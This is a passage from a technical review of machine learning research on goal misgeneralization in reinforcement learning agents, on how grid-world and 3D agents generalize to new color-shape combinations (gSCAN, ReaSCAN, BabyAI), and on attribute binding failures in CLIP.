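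Training even gave two parts of the same CoinRun agent different goals. The policy, which chooses actions, learned to go right, while the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, learned to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest next to that wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it. If the policy had shared the goal of reaching the wall, the agent would have stopped there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

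The two percent threshold does not apply to every environment. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, then let its position vary within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training can fail to correct a wrong goal when few training rooms distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose the reward in each room lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in a fraction α of the training rooms. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α in average reward. Training seldom finds the best possible policy. If it stops within ε of the best average reward, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal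 whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if only one red-key room in a thousand contained a red ball, an agent that went to the ball every time would lose at most 0.001 in reward per episode on average.

In their experiments, ordinary training on random rooms needed about 10% contrasting rooms in two small simulated worlds and about 1% in a third. They compared it with methods that look for rooms where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best policy would:

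regret(π, room) = best possible reward in the room − reward that π earns there

An agent that goes to the red ball has high regret in rooms with a red ball, so training methods that favor high-regret rooms make it practice there more often. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every such method taught the agent to find the cheese even when only 1% of training rooms had the cheese elsewhere. Ordinary training needed about ten times as many of those rooms.

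In a more complicated world with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible reward was wrong. A method that only replays rooms also cannot prevent the error if no contrasting room ever turns up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could still prevent it then with a method that edits existing rooms, if the edits could create the missing contrast. The methods also depend on the reward being correct in the contrasting rooms. In the red-key room, the designers would have to add a red ball, or let the software add one, and make sure that reaching it earned nothing when the instruction was "go to the red key".

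## New combinations of known words: the gSCAN grid world

Contrasting rooms can teach an agent what "red key" means, but designers cannot build them for every phrase. Four colors, three shapes and two size words make 45 descriptions of an object. A useful agent should understand "yellow key" after learning "yellow" from boxes and "key" from keys of other colors. This ability is called systematic generalization, or systematicity.

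Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made systematicity central to a debate about neural networks in 1988. They observed that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and argued that the neural networks of the time could not explain why the two abilities go together. Systematicity depends on compositionality, which *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) defines as the principle that the meaning of a complex expression comes from the meanings of its parts and the rules for combining them. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (Gao, Huang and Mooney, 2020) gives the example of a child who has seen red squares, green squares and yellow circles and recognizes a red circle at first sight.

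### A grid made of symbols

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, introduced gSCAN (short for "grounded SCAN") to test whether agents can do the same. The original SCAN paired instructions such as "walk left" with sequences of actions, but it had no scene, so a network could translate one string into the other without finding any object. gSCAN adds a six-by-six grid containing an agent and several objects. A typical instruction is "walk to the small red circle". Others tell the agent to push or pull an object, or to move in a certain way, such as "cautiously". The network must produce the whole sequence of steps and turns from the instruction and the starting grid.

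The objects are circles, squares and cylinders in four colors and four sizes. The network receives 16 numbers for each cell, almost all of them zero, instead of a picture. Four numbers encode color, three shape, four size, and five the agent's presence and heading. A red square of size 2 is represented by ones under "red", "square" and "size 2" in the same cell. The input therefore shows which color belongs to which shape, and no object can be hidden or badly lit. If the agent goes to the wrong object, the error must arise in how the network processes this input.

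The network learns to imitate the 367,933 demonstrations in the training set. Ruis and colleagues then test it on several sets of episodes, each testing a kind of combination that they kept out of training. They score by exact match, so an episode counts as a success only if every action is correct.

The gSCAN baseline network has a recurrent part for the instruction, a convolutional part for the grid, and a second recurrent part that produces the actions one by one. The researchers trained it three times.

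| Test | What the training set contained | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The same kinds of episode as the test | 97.7% | 0.2 |
| Yellow squares | Yellow squares as targets, but never named by color | 55.0% | 39.4 |
| Red squares | Red squares in the background, but never as targets | 23.5% | 21.8 |
| Small circles | Circles of size 2 as targets, but never described as "small" | 35.0% | 2.4 |
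| New direction | Targets in every direction except southwest | 0.0% | 0.0 |

### Squares and small circles

Yellow squares were the target in 16,725 training demonstrations, but the instructions always called them "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". The test instructions called them "the yellow square". Training had included the word "yellow" with circles and cylinders, so the network had the information it needed to interpret the phrase. The standard deviation was 39 points, so runs of the same design on the same data must have scored very differently, much as the maze agents trained with different random seeds did.

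The network did worst on red squares when the instruction gave the color. For "the red square" it scored 8.5%, about half the 16.7% expected from picking an object at random and walking to it correctly. For "the square", when the target was red, it scored 52.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The below-chance score suggests that the network was avoiding red squares, which would have been consistent with every demonstration because none had a red square as its target. Gao and colleagues show an episode in which the baseline should have gone to a small red square but attended to two small blue squares and went to one of them. They describe this mistake as common when the scene contains similar objects that were targets in training.

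The word "small" is hard for a different reason: its meaning depends on the other objects. In training, a circle of size 2 was sometimes called "the big circle" because it was next to a smaller one. In the test, a circle of that size was the smaller of the two, and the agent had to compare them. The baseline was worse at this than its 35% score suggests. When the instruction also named a color, as in "the small red circle", the score rose to 53%. But such a grid always contains exactly two red circles, so an agent that understood "red circle" and then guessed would be right half the time.

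### Making the missing examples

Ruis and colleagues also tried GECA ("good-enough compositional data augmentation"), a method Jacob Andreas had developed for text. GECA looks for phrases that occur in similar contexts and swaps them to make new training examples. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced", it produces "the wug danced". For gSCAN, it also has to edit the grid. It can turn a demonstration of walking to a red circle into one of walking to a red square by replacing the circle with a square and keeping the actions the same.

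GECA raised the score on red squares from 24% to 79%, and to 98% when the instruction was simply "the red square". On yellow squares, the score with GECA was 35%, which was lower than without it and just as variable.

Ruis and colleagues base their explanation on what was withheld from training for each test. The network had never seen a red square as a target, and GECA supplied 83,887 examples in which it was one. Yellow squares had been targets all along, but the network had not seen them linked to their color word. The researchers suspect that GECA produced too few instructions containing "yellow" to outweigh the many that said only "the square".

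Their own counts make this explanation doubtful. In the augmented data, red squares and yellow squares both appeared as targets, but no instruction named either by color. Yet the network handled "the red square" almost perfectly and usually failed on the yellow one. Red-square targets outnumbered yellow-square targets by nearly eight to one, which may partly explain the difference.

GECA also lowered the score on the random test, from 98% to 88%. It assumes that phrases found in similar contexts are interchangeable, but the verbs and adverbs in gSCAN are not.

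### Finding the target and getting there

In the new-direction test, the target was southwest of the agent. Training had included walking west and walking south, but never one after the other. The network failed every episode in every run. It usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then didn't turn. In 63% of episodes it ended in the correct row or column.

To find out whether such failures began with the choice of object, Ruis and colleagues looked at the network's attention. At each step j, the part that produces the actions gives every cell k a weight α_jk. The weights add up to one, and the network reads a weighted average of the cells' features h_k:

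c_j = Σ_k α_jk h_k

On the random test, the target's cell had the highest average weight in 94% of episodes. In the new-direction test, the weight was also on the correct cell, so Ruis and colleagues concluded that the network had located the target but could not produce the route. But among the episodes that the network got wrong with squares and small circles, the target had the highest weight in only 0.08% for yellow squares, 4% for small circles and 47% for red squares. This suggests that, unlike in the new-direction test, the agent told to go to the yellow square had the wrong referent from the start.

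Attention is limited evidence for either conclusion. A high weight on a cell means the cell's features made up much of what the network read at that step, but the network may not have used them to choose its movement. A cell's features also describe more than one object, because the convolutional part mixes information from neighboring cells. Its widest filters span seven cells, on a grid only six cells wide.

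An agent can go to the right object while its attention points elsewhere. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020), in *Think before you act*, retrained the baseline with an extra task in which its attention, summed over all steps, had to point to the target's cell. When the target was a red square, its attention pointed to the right cell in 5% of episodes, but its actions were entirely correct in 12%. So in at least about 7% of episodes, the agent went to the red square and acted correctly while its attention pointed to the wrong cell.

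In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) object that the 47% for red squares doesn't fit the conclusion that the network failed to identify the target, since it was attending to the correct object in nearly half of the errors. Some of these errors may have been unused referents, in which the network located the red square but did not act on it. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt found such errors in another version of the network, which predicted the target's location separately. It located red squares in 65% of episodes but acted correctly in 19%. When they used the prediction to direct the network's attention, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. Results for both versions varied a good deal between runs.

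Telling the network where the target is provides a stronger test than inspecting its attention. Sikarwar and colleagues added the number of the target's cell to the end of each instruction and trained a network on these instructions. It still scored 0% on the new-direction test. This network was newer and better than the original baseline, so the result doesn't directly explain the baseline's errors, but it shows that a network can fail this test completely even when given the target's location.

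### Later networks and the squares

Within about a year, other designs had nearly solved the tests that concern the referent. Gao and colleagues represented the grid as a collection of objects. Over four rounds, their model updates each object's representation with information from the others, using the instruction to weight each one's contribution. This helps with a word like "small", which requires comparing objects. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, used a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with attention in both directions between the words and the grid. Sikarwar and colleagues then modified that design and named the result GroCoT.

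| Test | Gao and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Red squares | 80.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Small circles | 87.3% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| New direction | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pulling while spinning | 33.6% | 22.2% | 22.9% |

These networks trained on the same demonstrations as before, which permitted a rule that excluded red squares, but they did not learn that rule. The original failures therefore came from the network's inductive bias as well as from the data. When Qiu and colleagues removed the attention between words and grid, the networks' scores on the first three tests fell to 31%, 32% and 43%.

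These networks needed far more practice than the child in the example. On most tests, scores dropped sharply when Qiu and colleagues used less than about 40% of the training set, or roughly 144,000 demonstrations, even though the language has only 18 words.

Sikarwar and colleagues also worked out how a network can combine two words that it has never met together. They reduced the task to naming the target's cell and trained a very small transformer, with a single layer and a single attention head. For an instruction with a color and a shape, the score of an object in cell i is approximately

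L_i ≈ 2 + Σ_j α_ij s_j

where the sum runs over the two words. A word adds a large amount if it matches the object and little if it doesn't. For "red cylinder", a red cylinder gets two large amounts, a red circle or a blue cylinder gets one, and a green square gets none. The network picks the highest score. In the red-key room, the same calculation would rank the red key first and leave the red ball and the blue key behind it, even if no red key had ever been a target.

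Yet even this network did poorly at first on one kind of new combination, where the target was a green square. Green squares had appeared in its training data only as distractors. It had no trouble with red circles, which had not appeared in training in any role. Sikarwar and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to rule out green squares as targets. When they removed about three quarters of the green-square distractors from the training data, the score rose to 100%.

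### Harder descriptions

gSCAN does not always require an agent to combine words. In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found that the agent needed both the color and the shape in only about 63% of the yellow-square and red-square tests. In most of the others, one of the two words was enough, for example because the grid contained just one yellow object. The best networks couldn't have reached 99% by using single words alone, but weaker networks may have earned part of their scores that way.

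Wu and colleagues responded by building ReaSCAN, a benchmark that uses descriptions such as "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". They chose distractors so that an agent that misreads part of the description is likely to end up at another object. On ReaSCAN, Gao and colleagues' network scored 92% on yellow squares but only 42% on red ones. GroCoT later reached 99.6% on yellow squares and 93.1% on red ones. Its remaining difficulty with red squares seems to have the same source as the trouble with green squares, since training data without red squares in the background gave better results with fewer than half as many examples.

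Most of the remaining errors on ReaSCAN come from misidentifying the target. When Sikarwar and colleagues gave GroCoT the grid cell containing the target, it scored 99.9% on every ReaSCAN test of new combinations.

One of those tests turned out to be unfair. Its commands chain two clauses that each begin with "that is". For example, the agent might have to find a red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder that is in the same column as a green circle. The second clause describes the cylinder. In training, however, the second clause had always begun with "and" and described the first object, so nothing in the data showed that a second "that is" works differently. GroCoT scored 27% on this test. When Sikarwar and colleagues replaced the second "that is" with "and", the network's answer stayed the same 93% of the time. It had been going to the wrong object because it took the second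 clause to describe the first object, which was consistent with all its training. After they added chained clauses to the training set, it scored 85.6% on chains one clause longer than any it had trained on.

### The tests that stayed hard

On gSCAN itself, the tests that remain hard concern actions. In one, the agent must pull an object "while spinning" after learning to pull and to spin separately. Qiu and colleagues' agent ended in the correct cell in 88% of these episodes but got the whole action sequence right in only 22%. Sikarwar and colleagues point out that an agent's final position doesn't always show what it was aiming for, because pushing and pulling move the agent away from the target's original position. Still, GroCoT did no better on this test when given the target's location, scoring 23%.

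Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, raised the score on pulling while spinning from 22% to 80%. Their method writes related instructions for the same grid, such as pulling the object without spinning, and a first network solves them. A second network then receives up to 16 of these solved examples along with the real instruction. The method scored 3% on the new-direction test and 0% on the adverb "cautiously", which appears in a single training example.

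Spilsbury and colleagues trace the difference to the patterns of actions in the training data. During training they keep changing which symbol stands for which action, so that the second network has to rely on the examples it receives. Under this relabeling, pulling while spinning follows the same pattern as pushing while spinning, which is common in the data. Only 6% of the data has the pattern needed for the new direction, and only 0.0001% has the one for "cautiously". Even with ideal examples chosen by hand-written rules, the network reached just 50% in the new direction.

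More recent work on new combinations often uses only text, with no scene. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports nearly perfect scores on every test in the original, text-only SCAN, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses SCAN and three other text benchmarks. A system can do well on these without choosing between two objects. Tests in simulated 3D rooms and on robots require this choice and make it harder, because the agent must also work out from pixels which color belongs to which shape.

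## Conditions under which agents interpret new combinations correctly

The first gSCAN network often went to the wrong object when an instruction combined familiar words in a new way. A few months earlier, in a 2019 study of systematicity, Hill and colleagues had found that an equally ordinary network did well on a similar test. They trained agents by reward to find objects by color and shape, then gave them pairs of words the agents had never received together. The agents chose the right object more than 90% of the time. The researchers then changed the environment in several ways to find out what this success depended on.

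### Red hats and green hats

Hill and colleagues tested an agent that had no component designed for combining words. They used ten colors and ten shapes, and trained the agent on every color-shape pair except four: red hat, green hat, red ice lolly and green ice lolly. The agent had therefore trained on "red" with eight other shapes and "hat" with eight other colors before it had to find a red hat.

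Each room held two objects, and the wrong one could match the target in color or type, such as a red ball or a green hat when the target was a red hat. An agent that picked at random would be right half the time.

The table gives the average accuracy in this test and two related ones.

| Task | What the network saw | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and shape | Grid world, fixed view from above | 0.99 | 0.91 |
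| Color and shape | 3D room, through the agent's eyes | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Placing an object on a bed | Grid world, fixed view from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Placing an object on a bed | Grid world, view centered on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Placing an object on a bed | 3D room, through the agent's eyes | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Color and shape, answering "left" or "right" | One still image of a 3D room | 0.95 | 0.80 |
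| Color and shape, moving to the object | 3D room, through the agent's eyes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agents in the 3D room did slightly better with color and shape than those in the grid world. But each average comes from only five agents, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

### A view centered on the agent

The difference was clearer in the placing task, where the agent learned to pick up ten objects but practiced putting only three of them on a bed. When it had to put the other seven there, it succeeded 63% of the time in the 3D room and 40% of the time in the grid world. The grid-world agent sometimes failed because it ran out of time without doing anything decisive, not because it chose the wrong object.

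The grid-world agent saw the whole nine-by-nine room from above. Its position in the image changed as it moved, so the same step toward a bed could look different in every part of the room. When Hill and colleagues replaced that view with a five-by-five view centered on the agent, its success rate on new objects rose to 60%, although the training task became harder.

The smaller view also hid part of the room, and having to remember hidden objects might have helped the agent. To check this, the researchers kept the agent at the center of the view but enlarged it until the whole room was always visible. The agent still succeeded 64% of the time, so hiding objects was not the cause.

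A centered view most likely helps because it keeps the agent in the same place in every image, so the network does not have to locate it. In the fixed view, a carried object covered the agent and left no sign of where it was, but this does not seem to explain the difference, because making the agent visible behind the object did not help.

*Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) reports a similar benefit in a video game. Agents trained on five levels could win up to 90% of new ones when they had a narrow view that was centered on them and turned with them. However, the test used new levels, not new combinations of words.

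### Many views of each object

An agent in a 3D room also sees each object from many distances and angles as it moves. To measure how much this helps, Hill and colleagues compared the agent with a classifier that received only the first image of an episode and had to say whether the named object was on the left or right. The two networks were the same except for the final layer. On new pairs of color and shape, the classifier was right 80% of the time and the agent was right every time.

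The researchers suggest that the changing views act as extra training data, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate this cause. The agent could walk closer during the test, while the classifier had to judge from a distance, which may be why the classifier made mistakes even on familiar pairs. The agent also learned from reward and the classifier from correct answers.

Another possible cause is the language. An instruction such as "find a red ball" already separates color from shape, which might teach the agent to do the same. Hill and colleagues therefore trained some agents without instructions, in a grid world with two kinds of object. These agents had to collect one object to find out which kind earned a reward, then collect the rest of that kind. In episodes where the first object was right, they also did much better than chance on new pairs of color and shape. With enough training,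 they did almost as well as agents that received instructions. This suggests that language can't be the only source of the ability, at least in this simple task.

### "Find something that is not a teddy"

Negation was much harder for the same kind of agent. In a room with two objects, the instruction might be "find a teddy" or "find something that is not a teddy". The agent learned positive instructions for every object but negated instructions for only some of them. Hill and colleagues then tested negated instructions on eight objects that the agent had only been told to find.

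| Words used with "not" in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

After training on six words, the agent did worse than chance. When told to find something that was not a teddy, it was more likely to go to the teddy than to the other object.

Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned each negated phrase as a list of other objects from its training. The six words included "book", "bottle" and "candle", so the agent could have learned "not a book" as a name for bottles, candles and the rest of that set. Such a list would work in training but would not help the agent interpret "not a teddy". The agent had seen the word "teddy" only in instructions to find one, which may be why it went to the teddy.

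The number of words made a large difference to how well the agent interpreted new negations. With 100 words, one rule that works for every word may be easier to learn than a separate list for each. Even with 100 words, the agent got 22% of new negations wrong.

The placing task shows a similar pattern. In an earlier version in the 3D room, the agent practiced placing nearly 20 objects instead of three, and then placed new objects correctly more than 90% of the time. That version also differed in other ways, such as having both a bed and a tray.

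### More variety or more data

A larger vocabulary brings more variety and can also bring more data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two by training image classifiers to name two attributes of a single object. The classifiers got better at recognizing new combinations when the training data included more colors, shapes or other values, and more combinations of them, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations.

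With enough variety, the networks came to represent a combination as a sum of its parts. If u stands for the numbers inside the network that represent an object, then

u(red square) = u(red) + u(square)

A network with this structure can work out a combination it has never seen:

u(blue square) = u(blue circle) + u(red square) − u(red circle)

Uselis and colleagues proved that when the sums are exact, seeing each value in two combinations is enough for perfect performance on all the others. Their networks needed far more variety than that to form such sums.

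In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same benefit from variety in networks that generate images. Training on many combinations with few examples of each worked better than training on few combinations with many examples of each. Neither study involved an agent that had to choose between objects, but both support the view that Hill and colleagues' larger vocabularies helped by adding variety, not just more practice.

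### Learning single words first

The order of training can matter as well as its content. Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, trained agents in a 3D room with four objects, using five colors and five shapes. They held out five of the 25 color-shape pairs, with each color and each shape appearing in exactly one of the five. An agent passed if it averaged at least 9 points per episode, earning 10 for reaching the right object and losing 3 for bumping into a wrong one.

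Agents trained on two-word instructions from the start passed the test on held-out pairs after about 95,000 episodes. Other agents first trained on single words, where "blue" could mean a blue object of any shape and "cube" a cube of any color. These agents then needed only about 5,500 episodes of two-word instructions to pass.

Training on single words first did not reduce the total amount of training, because that stage took 168,000 episodes. But it improved performance on a harder test, in which each target was a pair of objects and the instruction named one color and two shapes, as in "red cube sphere". On unfamiliar combinations, agents trained in both stages averaged 5.6 points. Agents trained only on two-word instructions averaged −5.1, and training them on the same word pairs for as long as the two-stage agents lowered their average to −23.2.

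Single-word instructions force the agent to ignore one attribute of the target. When the instruction is "blue", the target can be any shape, so an agent that ties the word to one shape loses reward over many episodes. Two-word instructions give the agent less reason to learn color and shape separately, because they specify both.

In *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments*, Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) taught agents eight prepositions for relations between objects, such as "above" and "behind". The agents learned them only when the prepositions were introduced gradually. Agents given all eight at once still chose among the four possible targets at chance level after 3.5 million episodes. Agents that began with two, then moved on to four and finally all eight, reached the required 80% success rate in 2.2 million episodes and then succeeded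 on 76% of held-out instructions.

In the same study, agents learning words like "few" and "those" could learn all eight at once, and they did about as well on held-out instructions as agents that learned in stages. Starting with simpler instructions mainly helped agents learn the training task in these experiments. Once they had learned it, they could interpret new combinations whether or not they had learned in stages.

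### Networks that handle objects separately

In BabyAI, the grid world of keys, balls and boxes, agents normally see every combination in training. In *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning*, Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues (2025) held out six of its 18 color-object pairs, including "red box" and "green ball", and compared several networks. In two of their six levels, the held-out instructions also included new sequences of doors or new combinations of whole phrases.

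A plain network, which joins the instruction to the rest of its processing just before choosing an action, succeeded in 74% of test episodes on average. A network called FiLM, which uses the instruction to adjust how it processes the scene, averaged 9%. The researchers' design, ICMO, averaged 97%. It applies small specialized networks to each grid cell separately and uses its memory, which includes the instruction, to select which other cell is relevant.

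These averages combine very different results across levels. The plain network succeeded in 99% of episodes in a level where the agent visits objects in order, but in only 46% in a level with a single short instruction, although the held-out pairs were the same. It trained for 20 million frames on the first level and 8 million on the second. FiLM's low score is partly a failure to learn, since it earned little reward on some levels even with familiar instructions. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues ran each network only twice per level.

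The researchers recommend introducing the instruction late, but their results more strongly support handling cells separately. A version of their design that received the instruction at the start, as FiLM does, still succeeded in 89% of test episodes on the level with short instructions, compared with 4% for FiLM.

Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, also found an advantage in processing objects separately. Their agent runs the same small network on each object, uses the instruction to weight the object's features, and adds up the results. It could follow "grasp red tree" after learning about red things and trees separately. It failed with flowers because the word "flower" had never appeared in training. Similarly, robot policies in *BURGER* (2026), a benchmark in which robots draw pictures, could draw one familiar object to the left of another in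 a new pairing, but could not draw kinds of object missing from their training.

BabyAI's grid symbols and Karch and colleagues' object features already specify which color belongs to which object, so the network doesn't have to work this out from pixels. A pretrained text encoder can help with words that the agent never trained on. When Lin and colleagues used the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, their agent averaged 6.9 points on instructions with five new colors, as in "cyan prism".

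### Why some studies report failure

Agents in BabyAI have also clearly failed on a new combination. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) trained agents on images of the grid instead of symbols, and removed all yellow balls from training. The agents then had to find a yellow ball among similar objects. Those that imitated a planner's routes succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 13% when trained on a quarter of the data, and larger networks did no better.

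Success rose to about 70% when the researchers added flawed demonstrations, along with feedback that marked mistakes such as picking up the wrong object. These agents also received feedback during the test, so they could have picked up a wrong object, learned that it was wrong and tried another. When McCallum and colleagues ended episodes at the first wrong pickup, success hardly fell, but they tested this on familiar tasks, not on yellow balls.

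One difference between these studies is how many shapes the agent had seen in each held-out color.

| Study | Shapes met with each held-out color | What counts as success | Result on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 8 | Choosing the right one of two objects | 91% to 97% |
| Lin and colleagues | 4 | Averaging 9 of 10 points with four objects | Passed after 95,000 episodes |
| Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues, plain network | 2, besides doors | Completing the task | 46% to 99% on levels that name such pairs |
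| McCallum and colleagues, no feedback | 2 | Completing the task | 15% to 17% |
| Ruis and colleagues, first network on yellow squares | 2 | Getting every action right | 55%, varying widely between runs |

The studies with more variety report better results, as expected from the work on image classifiers, but they also differ in other ways, including in how they were scored. Hill and colleagues' agents could score 50% by guessing, while the gSCAN network had to produce an entire route without a mistake. Scoring can't fully explain the gap in results, because the gSCAN network did worse than guessing on red squares, which it had seen in training only as objects to pass by.

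The agent's view probably explains little of the disagreement about color and shape. The grid-world agent that found 91% of new color-shape pairs also looked down on the room from a fixed point, and a centered view helped only in the placing task. The network's design matters more. Later gSCAN networks and ICMO scored close to 100% on new pairs even though each color had appeared with only two other shapes.

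A direct test would keep Hill and colleagues' room and agent but reduce the number of shapes each color appears with from eight to two. If accuracy fell toward 50%, the variety of shapes would account for much of the disagreement. If it stayed above 90%, the explanation would have to be the scoring, the form of the input or the way the agents learn.

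## Matching colors to shapes in vision-language encoders

A robot, unlike an agent that receives a grid of symbols, has to work out from pixels which color belongs to which shape. Many robots do this with a vision-language encoder, a network that turns images and text into vectors that can be compared or passed to a policy. CLIP, the best-known such encoder, recognizes single colors and shapes well, but when an image contains two objects, it often can't tell the right caption from one that swaps their colors.

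### Two scenes with the same colors and shapes

Suppose one scene has a red cube and a blue sphere, and another has a blue cube and a red sphere. Both scenes contain the same colors and shapes, so telling them apart requires attribute binding, which means representing which color belongs to which object. The question of how a brain or a network does this is called the binding problem.

A simple code for an object has four entries, for red, blue, cube and sphere, with a 1 for each feature the object has. The code for a scene could then be the sum of the codes for its objects. Another code could have one entry for each combination of color and shape: red cube, red sphere, blue cube and blue sphere.

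| | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the cube | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Code for the sphere | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Sum of the two | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| One entry for each pair | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The sum is the same for both scenes, so later layers cannot recover the pairing from it. An agent that received only this sum could not tell a room with a red key and a blue ball from a room with a blue key and a red ball, so it could not determine whether the room contained a red key.

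Keeping a separate code for each object avoids the problem, and so does keeping an entry for each color-shape pair. But the number of pairs grows quickly, so eight colors and eight shapes need 16 entries as separate features and 64 as pairs. A network that uses pairs also has to learn about red cubes and red spheres separately, because the two share no entry. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) describe a tradeoff in which shared features help a network generalize to new objects but interfere with each other when it represents several objects at once.

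People make binding errors too. In 1982 the psychologists Treisman and Schmidt described illusory conjunctions, in which a person combines features of different objects. Someone who has to judge quickly, or whose attention is overloaded, may see a green square and a red circle and report a red square. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) summarizes Treisman's explanation that attention normally selects one location at a time and combines the features there. These errors are a clear case of perceptual misbinding because the person knows what "red square" means and is trying to answer correctly, but has paired the features wrongly.

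### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions, through a method called contrastive training. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. An image encoder turns every image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for every caption. The model then computes a score S_jk for each image j and caption k. The score is their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. For image j, training minimizes

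−log( exp(S_jj / t) / Σ_k exp(S_jk / t) )

where t controls how much a difference in scores matters. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption, so the loss falls as that caption's score rises above the others. Training applies the same formula to each caption, with the images as the options.

Suppose a batch contains a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, and the other captions describe a dog on a beach and a bowl of soup. Encoders that only detect what is present can easily pick the right caption, so learning which color goes with which shape would hardly reduce the loss.

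If the batch also contains the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere", encoders that sum features give it the same score as the correct caption, so the correct caption's probability can't exceed one half. The loss for this image then can't fall below log 2, about 0.69, until the encoders represent which color goes with which shape. Contrastive training therefore rewards this binding only when a batch contains captions or images that differ in binding and little else.

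Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue that ordinary collections of captioned images contain few such near misses. To see how much a model can achieve without them, they took two standard tests of matching images with captions and either shuffled the words of the captions or cut up and rearranged the images. Most models lost little accuracy. A model can therefore do well at the task CLIP trains on while ignoring how the parts of a scene fit together. This may be why CLIP fails to learn binding, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is a hypothesis.

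### Tests with swapped captions

Several groups have tested encoders on captions that contain the right words in the wrong arrangement. For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had experts write 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". On each example, a model earns the text score if it prefers the right caption for both images, the image score if it prefers the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both.

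Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a larger test from labeled photographs. In 28,748 cases, the model must choose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped. For example, if the right caption mentions a crouched cat and an open door, the wrong one mentions an open cat and a crouched door.

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, had models choose among five labels for computer-generated images of simple colored shapes. If the image shows a red cube and a yellow sphere, and the right label is "red cube", the wrong labels include "red sphere" and "yellow cube". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, also used generated images of two objects, and their model chose between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped.

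| Test | Chance | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground, text score | 25% | 30.8% |
| Winoground, image score | 25% | 10.5% |
| Winoground, group score | 16.7% | 8.0% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, swapped attributes in photographs | 50% | 62% |
| Lewis and colleagues, one object | 20% | 92.4% |
| Lewis and colleagues, two objects | 20% | 31.4% |
| Koishigarina and colleagues, two objects | 50% | 50% to 56% |

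People reached a group score of 85.5% on Winoground, while the best model Thrush and colleagues tested reached 14.5%, which is below chance. This is possible because a model that picks the same image for both captions gets no credit, while a model that guesses sometimes gets both right. But Winoground tests more than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

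The shapes that Lewis and colleagues used test binding more directly. CLIP named the color and shape of a single object almost every time, so it could recognize both. With two objects, a model that recognized every color and shape but not their pairing would usually narrow the five labels to three, then guess, and score about 33%. CLIP scored 31.4%, and in 98% of its errors it chose a label with either the right color or the right shape. However, it scored 27% and 7% on two other sets of color-shape pairs, so it must also have favored some wrong pairs over right ones.

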